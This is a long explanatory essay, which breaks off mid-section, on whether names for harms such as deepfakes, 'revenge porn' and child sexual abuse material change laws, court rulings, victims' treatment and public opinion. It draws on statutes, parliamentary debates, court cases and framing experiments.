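# How the Naming of AI Harms Affects Laws, Victims and Public Concern

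## What a name can change, and how to tell whether it did

People use artificial intelligence to harm one another in ways that had no common names a decade ago, and some of the names are still disputed. A "deepfake" is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that could pass for real. "Revenge porn" is an older phrase for sexual pictures shared without the consent of the person in them, and many people now also use it for AI-made pictures. "Killer robots" are weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Victims, charities, lawyers and researchers have objected to terms like these, proposed others, and asked newspapers, police forces and parliaments to adopt them.

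Campaigners expect a better name to change what the law covers, how police, courts and acquaintances treat victims, and how worried the public becomes. Each of these effects could occur without the others, though people often treat them as a single claim. For example, a legislature might adopt a kinder word without changing anyone's rights or duties, and a frightening word might alarm readers who still see no need for a new law.

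### The name, the title and the definition

The everyday name for a harm, the name in a law's title and the term the law defines often don't all match. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent. People commonly call the AI-made ones deepfakes, and the Act's full title uses that word: "Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks". The criminal section instead uses "digital forgery", which it defines as an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, AI or other technical means, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one.

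If the victim is an adult, a prosecutor must also prove that the accused knowingly published the forgery online without her consent, and either intended harm or caused it. She must not have voluntarily shown in public what the forgery depicts, and the content must not be a matter of public concern. Newspaper readers would call a faked video of a senator taking a bribe a deepfake, but this section of the law doesn't cover it because it is not intimate. The section also excludes a nude composite so clumsy that nobody would believe it, however much it humiliates the woman in it.

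A law's operative definition is the wording that decides which acts it covers, and its scope is the set of acts, people and systems it covers. Its everyday name can differ greatly from both. Most Americans know the large budget law of 2025 as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. But the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense points out in *What's in a Name?* that Congress removed the provision that gave it that name to comply with Senate rules, so the law formally has no name.

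Courts apply a law's definition rather than its title. Killion's *Understanding Federal Legislation* (2022), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, explains that a short title becomes part of the law but seldom settles a dispute, because legislators choose it for convenience or effect. The Supreme Court said in 1947 that titles and headings "cannot limit the plain meaning of the text", and a federal appeals court quoted that statement in *Campbell v. Allied Van Lines* when it refused to let a section's title override its wording.

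The rule can defeat a claim even when the claimant fits the ordinary meaning of the word. An American finance law protects whistleblowers against retaliation and defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. An employee of Digital Realty reported suspected violations only to senior management. He was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, and an appeals court let his claim go ahead. Killion recounts that the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2018, holding that judges must follow an explicit definition even when it differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

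### How a name can reach the text of a law

A name that binds nobody can still influence the people who write the binding part, and the people who read it.

A name first affects a law through its drafters, who have to pick a term before they can define it and tend to pick one already in use. In *Drafting guidance* (2024), the lawyers who write the British government's bills advise one another that the natural meaning of a defined term may influence how readers interpret its definition. Their example of a label to avoid is "child" for a young person in care. Campaigners can also get a term into a bill without first popularizing it, since interest groups sometimes supply the bill's language themselves.

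An everyday word has the most influence on a law when drafters leave it undefined. The Department of Justice Canada tells its drafters to define a term only when they want to depart from its commonly understood meaning. The common meaning of an undefined word then serves as its legal definition, so a shift in usage could change the scope of the law without any vote.

The other legal route is through judges, who usually need some doubt about the text before they turn to the label. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a law implementing the treaty against chemical weapons to charge a woman who spread irritating chemicals in a private feud. Read literally, the law's definition of "chemical weapon" was broad enough to cover her conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court held that when the breadth of a definition creates ambiguity, judges may consider the ordinary meaning of the term defined.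 No ordinary speaker would have used "chemical weapon" for what she did, so the Court read the law as not applying to her.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought this illegitimate. Marquette Law School's commentary, *Bond v. United States*, quotes his complaint that no earlier opinion had let ordinary meaning prevail over the unambiguous words of a definition. The main disagreement was over whether the definition was ambiguous. Lord Hoffmann had stated a milder version of the principle in a 2005 British tax case, *HM Inspector of Taxes v Dextra Accessories Ltd*. He said that a definition may give a word an unusual meaning, but if the definition is unclear, Parliament's choice of word may help clarify it.

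Headings can also influence how a court decides an unclear case. In 2016 the Supreme Court had to decide which earlier convictions lengthen the sentence for possessing child pornography. The statute listed three kinds of sexual abuse and ended with the words "involving a minor or ward", which could apply to the whole list or only to its last item. The majority found that the headings of another chapter of the criminal code followed the same order in nearly the same words, and decided that the phrase applied only to the last item. Convictions for the first two kinds of abuse therefore counted even if the victim was an adult.

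Judges differ in how far they will take this approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) describes the main divide in American courts, between purposivists, who favour the reading that advances a statute's purpose, and textualists, who keep mainly to its words.

In *Bond*, the Court relied on ordinary meaning to read the law more narrowly. In the whistleblower case, ordinary meaning would have made the law wider, and the Court refused to apply it. Two cases are thin evidence, but they give campaigners reason to fear that courts may read a broad definition more narrowly when it has a narrow everyday name. "Revenge porn" is an obvious candidate because it implies a vengeful motive.

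Reporters and legislators form a looser route, by way of a law's popularity. Jones (2012), in *Do Short Titles Matter?*, interviewed members of the British and Scottish parliaments, drafters and officials. Many thought that a title could help a bill become law, and a minority of the legislators said that titles had affected their own votes. American congressional offices certainly act as if titles matter. Many hand the job of inventing them to younger staff, according to research by Jones that WPTV reported in *What's the strategy behind those catchy legislation titles?*

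Legislators' accounts of their own votes are weak evidence. An experiment gives firmer evidence, though about voters rather than legislators. In *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022) showed 524 American adults descriptions of laws and changed only the title: an acronym, a victim's name, a sponsor's name or something generic. Right-leaning participants rated a conservative law at about nine out of ten under an acronym and about six under a victim's name. Left-leaning participants showed no effect, and titles had no effect on ratings of the liberal or nonpartisan law. The effect on memory was more even, with people nearly twice as likely to recall an acronym as a generic title. So a title may help a law get noticed, but the narrower effect on approval needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

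### Did the name change the law?

One can test the legal claim by comparing the text from before and after the change of name and checking whether any act, person or system has moved in or out of scope. If none has, the legislature has changed only the label. Congress did this in 2010 with Rosa's Law, which replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in federal statutes. Congress wrote in *111th Congress Public Law 256* that it made the substitution "without any intent to" change coverage, eligibility, rights, responsibilities or definitions.

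The drafting record (committee reports, debates, earlier versions of the bill) can show what legislators thought they were doing. For Rosa's Law, the record agrees with the text. The committee wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 111-244* that the new term would have the same meaning as the old one, and that the purpose of the change was to support the equality of all individuals, without regard to disability. That purpose concerns how people with disabilities should be treated, and the committee took care not to change the law's scope.

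When scope changes along with the name, it is harder to tell whether the name was the cause, because other things have usually changed too. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has "Deepfakes" in its title, but at least five things other than the spread of that word and the alarm it may have caused could have led Congress to act.

One is a gap in the law. Victims already had a federal right to sue over intimate pictures shared without consent, but that law did not explicitly address digitally made or altered images, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes the question of whether that law covers them as unsettled. Some members of Congress had introduced bills to close the gap, and they would have had reason to do so whatever the pictures were called.

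Organised pressure can also explain a change that seems to come from a name. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American child-protection body, records in *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* that it supported the bill with other advocates and survivors. Advocates bring testimony, draft clauses and votes as well as vocabulary, so a historian who credits the vocabulary has to separate its effect from the effects of the rest. Company lobbying can also narrow a definition that a vivid name would have widened.

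Constitutional limits also shape definitions. American courts do not let legislators restrict protected speech based on speculative harms, as Killion explains, and they may examine whether Congress documented the harm. Drafters who expect a challenge therefore write narrower clauses. The Act's exclusion of matters of public concern looks like one of these, and the Act would have needed it whatever the harm was called.

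A scandal can also lead to both a name and a law. Sheppard and colleagues note that many American laws, including Megan's Law, bear the names of murdered or exploited children, and in those cases the crime came first. A notorious deepfake could likewise popularize a word and prompt a statute, without either causing the other.

The last possible explanation is imitation. Legislators copy from one another, and New York's law already explicitly covered digitally altered images. A state that borrows another state's definition may also adopt its terminology.

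For these reasons, a law's use of the new name does not show that the name caused the law. The law may even have spread the name, since reporters repeat terms they find in statutes. Stronger evidence would be a bill whose definition widened between drafts while its sponsors argued from the meaning of the new word. So would a comparison of two similar places under similar pressure, where only one adopted the word and their laws then differed in scope. Such evidence is rare, and researchers more often have to settle for showing that the dates do not fit the rival causes.

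### Did the name change anybody's mind?

Attitudes are easier to test, because a researcher can change the name and keep the rest the same. In a wording experiment, researchers randomly assign survey participants to read different words for the same thing, then ask them all identical questions. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the words. This is called a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a matter is worded or presented.

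Suppose a survey describes a shop camera that compares customers' faces with photographs of known shoplifters. Half the participants read that the shop uses "face matching", and half read that it uses "face surveillance". The name is the only difference between the two descriptions.

Now suppose that everybody reads "face matching", but half learn that the camera has reduced theft and the other half learn that it sometimes accuses the wrong customer. Both statements may be true, but they are different facts, so a difference in how the groups respond could not be attributed to the name.

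Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes two kinds of framing in political communication. Equivalence frames present the same information in logically equivalent ways, for example that two-thirds of voters support a policy or that one-third do not. Emphasis frames stress different aspects of an issue. Renaming a harm is equivalence framing only if both names refer to the same acts, which campaigners often deny. If the new name covers more than the old one, some participants in a study will be answering about a larger harm. Researchers can avoid this by describing the acts in full and varying only the label.

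Even then, the swap may not isolate the effect of the name. Brugman notes that logically equivalent wordings can convey different information, because the choice of wording hints at what the speaker thinks. A participant who reads "face surveillance" may reasonably infer that the survey's writer disapproves of the technology. The term has still changed her answer, but she has responded to a clue about the writer, and she might not respond that way once the term had become standard.

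Changing a word sometimes affects people's judgments and sometimes doesn't. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, on software that makes or supports decisions. The first used ten terms for the software, including "algorithm", "robot" and "computer program". The choice of term changed how complex people thought the software was and, in the second experiment's stories about work and hiring, how they evaluated it. Fischer, Grewenig and colleagues (2023), in *The E-Word*, surveyed more than 1,900 people in Germany about trying out policies on a small scale first, and varied whether the text used the word "experiment" for the trials. The estimated overall effect on support was zero, and the estimate was precise enough that a sizeable effect is unlikely.

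A good design also has a control group that reads no frame. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) gave 1,936 American adults a neutral definition of AI. In this emphasis experiment, some then read that AI could improve lives, others that it could end humanity, and others both claims or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a small gap of 0.17 standard deviations. The control group averaged 2.50, and neither sentence alone made a detectable difference from that. Without the control group, one might have concluded that the frightening sentence had reduced support for AI.

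Researchers must also measure worry separately from support for a remedy. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman told a national sample of Americans either the share of people who suffer from a problem, such as unsafe drinking water, or the share who do not. The negative version made people more worried, angrier and more likely to say that the problem deserved government attention. Other participants read about policies described either as reducing the bad outcome or as increasing the good one, and this wording made no difference to their support.

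The claim about victims can be tested the same way, with different questions. Participants read the same account of a case under different names, then say how far they blame the victim and whether the police should act. Their answers are still only opinions about a stranger. Records of how many victims report an offence, and of what police then do, are closer to evidence of actual treatment, but a new name often comes with a new law, a helpline or police training, any of which could also explain a change. Victims' own testimony is the best evidence of how a word feels to them, but weaker evidence of whether it changed what other people did.

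Experiments are also limited because most show people a word once and ask for an opinion a minute later. A campaign repeats its word for years, in competition with other words, to people who are only half listening. The effect could grow or fade over that time, and researchers can't tell which from a single exposure.

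## From "revenge porn" to "image-based sexual abuse"

Critics of the phrase "revenge porn" argue that talk of revenge led legislators to write offences that only a vengeful person could commit, which left other victims without a remedy. The claim is unusually testable, because Britain and the United States now have about twenty years of statutes, debates and court rulings to check it against.

### Where the name came from

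The 19th, an American news site, reported in 2024 that the origin of the term "revenge porn" is hard to establish, though websites in the early 2000s were already encouraging men to post intimate pictures of former girlfriends as "revenge" for a break-up. *A Dish Served Cold*, an article in the journal *Legal Studies*, traces the term to press coverage of Hunter Moore, who ran a website called IsAnyoneUp. Moore went to prison for identity theft and unauthorised access to a computer, not for publishing the pictures, but the phrase remained in use after his case and shaped later coverage.

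In nearly every newspaper story about revenge porn, a woman let her partner take or keep sexual pictures of her, she left him, and he published them. In 2014 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, used that story as a definition. The Justice Gap, a British legal magazine, quotes the committee as saying that revenge porn happens "usually following the breakup of a couple" and involves material originally provided by consent for private use. That definition leaves out a thief who copies pictures from a stranger's phone and somebody who films a woman secretly.

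### The case against the name

*Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (McGlynn and Rackley, 2017) makes the fullest legal argument against the phrase "revenge porn". Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, then law professors at Durham and Birmingham, object to both words. "Revenge" draws attention to the perpetrator's motive and away from the harm to the person pictured. It also fits only some cases, since people share such images for money, for a laugh, for status among their friends, or to control or blackmail somebody. "Porn" suggests choice and legitimacy, although the person pictured never chose publication. McGlynn and Rackley add that the word "porn" led some legislatures, at first including the one for England and Wales, to think an offence should depend on whether the image was pornographic or whether the perpetrator wanted sexual gratification.

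McGlynn and Rackley write that "terminology frames debates and options for legal redress". Legislators who hear "revenge porn" and picture a bitter former boyfriend will ask why he did it and make motive part of the crime. Because he already has the pictures, they will concentrate on distribution and neglect people who create images without consent. They will also target the person who first posts a picture, though much of the harm comes from the strangers who forward it and the websites that host it.

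Other critics object to what "revenge" implies about the victim. Fran Ridout, a barrister who helped to run a free legal service for victims, told King, in *Why it's time to rename and reclaim 'revenge porn'*, that the word suggests the victim did something wrong for which the perpetrator is seeking retribution. Researchers have tested whether the name makes people blame victims, but their experiments measure attitudes and don't address the scope of the law. The adult industry objects to "porn". Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, its American trade group, told The 19th that the word makes performers and platforms seem complicit in abuse. Campaigners have condensed these objections into a slogan, "It isn't revenge and it isn't porn", which Byline Times' *How The Media Is 'Economically Exploiting' Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2025) was still using a decade later.

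McGlynn and Rackley's evidence that the term "revenge porn" influenced the law is mostly that the term and many of the laws both focus on vengeful former partners. But a few notorious cases could have inspired both, so the claim needs evidence about how legislators chose their words.

### The replacements

McGlynn and Rackley credit the term "image-based sexual abuse" to an Australian news report of October 2015, and they used it the next month in evidence to the Scottish Parliament. They define it as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images", which covers hacked pictures, hidden cameras, doctored photographs and "upskirting" (photographing somebody under her clothes). They chose "sexual abuse" partly because many countries give complainants in sexual cases anonymity and special protection in court, and victims of image offences often had neither.

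Researchers have also used other terms. The American law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks wrote of "nonconsensual pornography" in 2014, which drops the reference to revenge but still calls the images pornography. Eaton and McGlynn (2020) used the same term in a review of psychological research for American policymakers, applying it only to sharing and threats to share. McGlynn had earlier criticised the term, though she and Rackley had allowed that different legal and political settings might justify different terms. The Australian researchers Nicola Henry and Anastasia Powell proposed "image-based sexual exploitation", modelled on "child exploitation material".

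"Non-consensual intimate imagery", or NCII, simply describes the picture and the lack of consent. Researchers who study the websites that host these images often use it, sometimes alongside the other terms. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) uses NCII, treats image-based sexual abuse as the umbrella term, and has a separate abbreviation for computer-made images. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on definitions.

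For a 2018 article, the media researcher Sophie Maddocks interviewed thirty activists, experts and scholars from twelve countries and seven professions about what they were trying to do with these alternatives. Their coinages included "digital rape". Maddocks regards "revenge pornography" as a victim-blaming term that could misdirect government policy. She found that her interviewees shared an understanding of the problem despite their different vocabularies, and thought they could build a lasting coalition on it. Her interviews are good evidence of why activists want a new name, but not of whether a legislator would write a different law under one, since everybody she spoke to already worked on the issue.

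The term "revenge porn" has survived partly because people recognise it and search for it. Ridout agreed that "image-based sexual abuse" was the better term, but warned that the public recognises "revenge porn" immediately. C. A. Goldberg, an American law firm that represents victims, uses both terms on its website because many survivors search for "revenge porn" when they need help. Britain's national helpline for victims has kept "revenge porn" in its name.

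### The motive test in England and Wales

Section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it a crime in England and Wales to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person in it and with the intention of causing that person distress. The section does not use the words "revenge porn". A court could not conclude that someone had this intention merely because distress was a natural and probable consequence of the disclosure. So a man who showed his friends such a picture of a former girlfriend for a laugh, and never meant her to find out, had not committed the offence, however obvious it was that finding out would distress her.

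This test came out of debates that *A Dish Served Cold* follows from July 2014, when Liberal Democrat peers proposed an offence that would apply only if the publisher intended somebody to look at the image for sexual gratification. Baroness Kennedy, a Labour peer and barrister, urged them to draft widely, "without specifying the nature of the motivation", because motives are hard to determine and the real question was consent. Baroness Barker, one of the sponsors, explained that their amendment dealt only with the first person to post an image, because "the act of revenge happens in the initial posting". Her remark is the clearest example in the record of a legislator using the idea of revenge to limit the offence.

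The sponsors withdrew that amendment. In October, Lib Dem Voice's *Lib Dem Peers try to make revenge porn a criminal offence* published a version that made it an offence to publish a private sexual image without consent where this "causes distress", whether or not the publisher meant it to. The government then proposed its own text, which required an intention to cause distress. Lord Marks, who led for the sponsors, accepted it and said that its elements largely mirrored theirs, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill* (2014). So in about three months, people campaigning under the same name backed three different tests: intended gratification, actual distress and intended distress.

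In November 2016 peers tried to extend the offence to people who were reckless about causing distress, and to those who threatened to publish. The minister, Baroness Williams, refused (Parallel Parliament, *Baroness Williams of Trafford*, 2016). She said the government had deliberately drafted the offence tightly and that it was working well, with more than 60 convictions since April 2015. She described malicious intent as "the revenge element of revenge porn, so to speak", and said it would be wrong to dilute it. She was using the popular name to defend a limit in the law, but that limit had already been there for over a year, and her "so to speak" suggests that she was using a familiar phrase to describe it more than reasoning from the phrase.

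Scotland had passed a broader law a few months before that debate. Its 2016 Act covers anyone who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an intimate picture, either intending to cause fear, alarm or distress or being reckless about causing it. The Scottish press and politicians had also been using the term "revenge porn", but McGlynn and Rackley record that a committee of the Scottish Parliament accepted the criticisms of it and recommended "non-consensual sharing of intimate images" instead. Scotland loosely fits the campaigners' theory, since its legislators heard the case against the name and passed a broader law, though they did so while the public was still using the old name.

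### Why the English test went

In 2019 the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, to review the offences. *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the summary of the commission's final report, gives two reasons for removing the motive requirement from the basic crime.

The Law Commission gives two reasons against a motive test. The first is that it lets people escape liability for conduct that harms the victim just as much, such as taking images as a joke, selling them, swapping them for other images, or sharing them to gain social status or because they felt like it. The second is that even when a suspect admits that he shared a picture without consent, the case fails if prosecutors can't prove why he did it. The Law Commission's *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims* reports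 hearing from many victims whose cases had never reached prosecution for this reason. The national helpline had made the same complaint, and The Independent's *Government told to criminalise ‘downblousing’ and sharing pornographic deepfakes* quotes its view that the law was leaving "thousands of people unsupported and unvalidated".

Official figures are consistent with the complaint but don't prove it. Police recorded at least 28,201 reports of the offence between April 2015 and December 2021. *A Dish Served Cold* cites prosecution figures for 2015–16 in which about 61% of reported cases led to no further action, and suggests that some of these cases lacked evidence of intent while in others the victim had withdrawn. It adds that proving a wish to cause distress may require an account of what the victim did to provoke it, which would invite questions in court about her conduct. The idea of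 revenge could plausibly hurt victims in this way even though the statute doesn't mention it, but this remains an inference because the article found no reported cases under section 33 to check it against.

The Commission proposed a base offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive. It received 354 written responses to its consultation, and more than 300 people and organisations supported a crime of this kind. The base offence would carry up to six months in prison. Taking or sharing an image for sexual gratification, or to cause humiliation, alarm or distress, would be a more serious crime with a maximum of two or three years, as would threatening to share one. The Commission compares the role of motive here with the distinction between murder and manslaughter, where the offender's state of mind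 affects how serious the crime is.

In a November letter, the Ministry of Justice (2022) promised amendments on the perpetrator's intent and the types of image covered. The Online Safety Act 2023 then replaced section 33 with a new group of sharing offences, and the basic offence does not require a particular motive. Parliament placed them in the Sexual Offences Act, as McGlynn and Rackley had wanted. But it used the term "intimate photograph or film" for what is shared, so the crime is called neither "revenge porn" nor "image-based sexual abuse".

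Campaigners had pressed for the change. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online* (2022) called the harm "image-based sexual abuse" and said that any offence must be based on consent, not the perpetrator's motivation. McGlynn and Rackley also sent the Commission detailed proposals. But the Commission's two reasons don't depend on either name, and someone who had only heard the harm called "revenge porn" could find both convincing.

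### American laws and free speech

Eaton and McGlynn counted 46 American states with laws on sharing intimate images by 2020. Just over half required proof that the perpetrator meant to humiliate, harass, intimidate, terrify or otherwise harm the victim. North Dakota required proof that the victim had suffered distress or harm. Maryland covered only material posted on the internet, although researchers have found that people most often spread these pictures by text message.

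Eaton and McGlynn argue that motive tests treat a breach of privacy as if it were harassment, and that criminal laws don't usually require proof of a particular motive. People have used the "revenge porn" label for all the laws below, and the tests still differ:

| Law | Year passed | Motive that prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 2004 | None |
| Arizona, original law | 2014 | None |
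| Illinois | 2014 | None |
| England and Wales, section 33 | 2015 | Intent to cause distress |
| Vermont | 2015 | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce |
| Scotland | 2016 | Intent to cause fear, alarm or distress, or recklessness about it |
| Arizona, amended law | 2016 | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce |
| Minnesota | 2016 | None |
| England and Wales, basic offence | 2023 | None |

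New Jersey passed its law, which has no motive test, before the phrase "revenge porn" became common. That fits the theory that the name led legislators to write narrower laws. But Illinois and Minnesota also passed laws without a motive test when the phrase was widely used, which the theory doesn't explain.

American legislators also had a reason for motive tests that was unrelated to the name. The First Amendment protects a great deal of offensive speech, and a law against publishing true pictures restricts speech according to its content. Requiring intent to harm makes such a law narrower and easier to defend in court. The requirement keeps the law from criminalizing a news photographer or bookseller who publishes a nude image without the subject's consent.

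This happened in Arizona. Its 2014 law contained no motive test. Booksellers, publishers and other plaintiffs, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, sued to block it, arguing that it would criminalize publishing newsworthy or artistic images. In 2015 the state agreed to a court order barring enforcement. In 2016 the legislature passed a narrower version that added a motive test and required that the person in the image had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The lawsuit can explain this change, but the popular name can't, because it stayed the same.

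Courts later ruled that the Constitution did not require a motive test. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court considered the case of Bethany Austin, who had found intimate pictures that another woman had sent to Austin's fiancé. After the engagement ended, Austin sent copies to one of his relatives to explain why. Her lawyers argued that the law was unconstitutional, partly because it did not require a malicious purpose. The court upheld it by five votes to two, with the majority reasoning that the law protects privacy, which the victim loses whatever the sender's motive. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that state's law, which a lower court had struck down the year before. It applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts use for restrictions on speech.

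Legislators still had reason to worry about free speech. Most states had passed their laws before any state supreme court had ruled on one, and the Arizona lawsuit gave them an example to avoid. A motive test could also help in court. When the Vermont Supreme Court upheld that state's law in 2019, it cited the rigorous intent requirement as one of the features that made the law narrow enough. The free-speech explanation is therefore strong for laws written between about 2014 and 2018, and weaker for any state that has kept its motive test since.

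### How much the name explains

England and Wales are the better place to look for an effect of the name, because the First Amendment can't explain the English test. The main rival explanation there is that English law already tended to require a motive. The Law Commission found that every existing English offence aimed at intimate images required a particular motive. The 2003 voyeurism offence required a sexual motive. The offences Parliament added for upskirting in 2019 and for photographing women while they breastfeed in 2022 required either a sexual motive or an intention to humiliate, alarm or distress, though nobody called any of these acts "revenge". An older offence of sending malicious messages, which prosecutors had already used against people who shared intimate pictures, required an intention to cause distress or anxiety. A government drafter in 2014 could have arrived at something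 very like section 33 just by following existing English law.

The name therefore played a smaller part. It probably helped determine which motive Parliament required, since the sponsors' first amendment had used sexual gratification, whereas a story about vengeful former partners makes causing distress the natural choice. It may also have made the limit easier to defend in 2016. The English record contains no sign that ministers would have accepted a consent-based offence if newspapers had used a different phrase. Baroness Kennedy put the argument for one to them in 2014, and they did not act on it.

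The term "revenge porn" may also have helped to get a law passed at all. Lord Marks told the House of Lords that the Ministry of Justice had at first thought existing offences largely covered the problem. *A Dish Served Cold* observes that "revenge pornography" caught the public's imagination, drew more campaigning than other forms of the same abuse, and overshadowed upskirting for years. McGlynn and Rackley concede that the term resonates with the public. If it did bring a narrow law sooner, campaigners who judge it only by how narrow that law was leave out part of its effect.

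Legislators have also changed the law without changing the name, which counts against a strong naming effect. In 2021, after a campaign by the domestic abuse charity Refuge, Parliament extended section 33 to threats but kept the motive test. Conversely, Congress wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act after a decade of criticism of the term "revenge porn" and used the neutral phrase "intimate visual depiction", but still included the harm test for adult victims.

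### Is the new name too broad for a criminal charge?

A broad name could instead group minor wrongs with serious ones. Under McGlynn and Rackley's definition, anyone who passes on a private sexual image without consent commits image-based sexual abuse, even if they are one of thousands who forward it or the recipient has already seen it. The definition also covers websites that host such images. A prosecutor who charged all of them with the same crime would be treating a careless teenager like a blackmailer. *A Dish Served Cold* similarly opposes criminalising trivial wrongs, and warns that even the Scottish recklessness test could make criminals of young people who share pictures of one another. It also keeps the term "revenge pornography" because, it argues, perpetrators do turn these pictures into pornography to take revenge.

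Scottish ministers had a similar worry and were reluctant to criminalise the "routine sharing of images on social networking sites". McGlynn and Rackley, who quote this phrase, argue that such sharing causes much of the harm because strangers spread the picture to far more people than the former partner does.

Their main reply is that the term names a field of policy, not a criminal charge. They write that legislators should consider all forms of image-based sexual abuse together so that they notice gaps between offences, but that not every form need be a crime and civil claims could deal with some. They want clear limits on the criminal law, including a defence for someone who reasonably believed that the person in the picture had willingly made it public.

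The Law Commission recommended several such limits. Parents who post a picture of their naked newborn share an intimate image without the child's consent, so the Commission excluded ordinary family pictures of young children. It also recommended a defence of reasonable excuse, which would protect a doctor who photographs an unconscious patient's injury, or a journalist whose only proof of an important story is an intimate picture. Sharing an image by accident would not be an offence.

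These limits answer much of the objection, and they would be necessary whatever the harm was called, because removing the motive test makes the offence cover images of the newborn and the unconscious patient. The objection that the label is unfair is harder to dismiss. A person convicted of "sexual abuse" for forwarding one picture might fairly complain that the words suggest something worse, and McGlynn and Rackley themselves insist that crimes should be labelled correctly. Under the 2023 Act, somebody who forwards an intimate picture for a joke, without reasonably believing that the person in it consents, can be guilty of the basic offence, which Parliament called sharing an intimate photograph or film rather than sexual abuse.

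## "Child pornography", "child sexual abuse material" and AI images of children

Critics of the term "child pornography" have mostly wanted a better word for acts that were already crimes, whereas critics of "revenge porn" blamed that name for laws that were too narrow. A United Nations treaty of 2000 used the term "child pornography" when it required countries to punish people who make, distribute or sell such material. The campaign to replace the term with "child sexual abuse material" is therefore a good test of what a change of name does by itself. The campaign became more complicated when people began using AI to make sexual images of children who do not exist, because the main argument for the new name is that a real child cannot consent.

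### The argument about consent

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material online and works to get it taken down, argues in *There’s #NoSuchThing as child pornography* that the phrase implies consent, although children cannot be complicit in their own abuse. ECPAT, an international network of children's rights groups, makes a similar argument in its *Overview of Terms and Recommendations*. It points out that people use "pornography" mainly for consensual acts between adults that are often legal to watch.

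Campaigners have spread the replacement terms for "child pornography" largely through the Luxembourg Guidelines, which have no legal force. A working group that included ECPAT, Interpol, UNICEF and the Council of Europe published them in 2016. The guidelines recommend "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) for material depicting the actual abuse of a child, and "child sexual exploitation material" for a wider class of sexualised content. Dąbrowska (2025) reports in *Terminological Developments in the Criminalization of Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that the second edition, published in March 2025, keeps these definitions and treats "child pornography" as a strictly legal term to be avoided in everyday use.

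The Internet Watch Foundation's #NoSuchThing campaign concentrates on newspapers. The Foundation and two other charities want editors to change their style guides and the British press to amend its Editors' Code of Practice. The Foundation's *Child sexual abuse material vs 'child porn'* (2025) also claims that courts have sometimes passed lighter sentences because people framed the material as pornography, but it names no such case. A researcher could test the claim by comparing sentences for similar offences before and after a country's courts changed their wording, if the maximum penalties stayed the same.

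### Which laws use which name

Dąbrowska compared the wording of the main international and European laws. The last column below shows whether each definition expressly includes "realistic images", a term that can cover a convincing picture of a child who does not exist.

| Law | Year | Term | Are realistic images expressly included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1989 | "pornographic performances and materials" | No definition |
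| Optional Protocol to that convention | 2000 | "child pornography" | No |
| Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime | 2001 | "child pornography" | Yes |
| Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention | 2007 | "child pornography" | No |
| EU Directive 2011/93 | 2011 | "child pornography" | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2021/1232 | 2021 | "online child sexual abuse material" | Yes, by reference to the 2011 directive |
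| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 2024 | "child sexual abuse or child sexual exploitation material" | No |

A law's name is a poor guide to whether its definition covers realistic images (last column). The only two laws in the table that include them in their own definitions use the old name, "child pornography", and the Council of Europe's drafters wrote theirs in 2001, long before AI image generators. The newest treaty, which had not come into force by November 2025, uses the new name but leaves realistic images out of its definition.

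Dąbrowska cites a 2024 survey by INHOPE, a network of reporting hotlines, which found that many countries still use "child pornography" and that national laws differ widely in which material they criminalise. The committee that monitors the Lanzarote Convention says that both problems complicate cross-border investigations. The differences in scope are probably the more serious obstacle, because police in two countries can cooperate while using different words for the same crime, but will find it much harder if the act is a crime in only one of them.

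American federal statutes still use "child pornography", although the Department of Justice prefers "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM). Three federal appeals courts have adopted CSAM. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) explains in a footnote that the Seventh Circuit would follow two other courts and use the term "where possible" because it more accurately reflects what the material depicts.

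### New names for the same crimes

Australia's federal parliament replaced the term "child pornography" with "child abuse material" in 2019. The change was meant to reflect more accurately the gravity of the crimes and the harm to victims, according to *Use of term CHILD ABUSE MATERIAL not CHILD PORNOGRAPHY* from the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation (ACCCE), which coordinates police work on these crimes. Like the reasons Congress gave for Rosa's Law, this purpose concerns how people should regard the subject, not which acts the law should cover.

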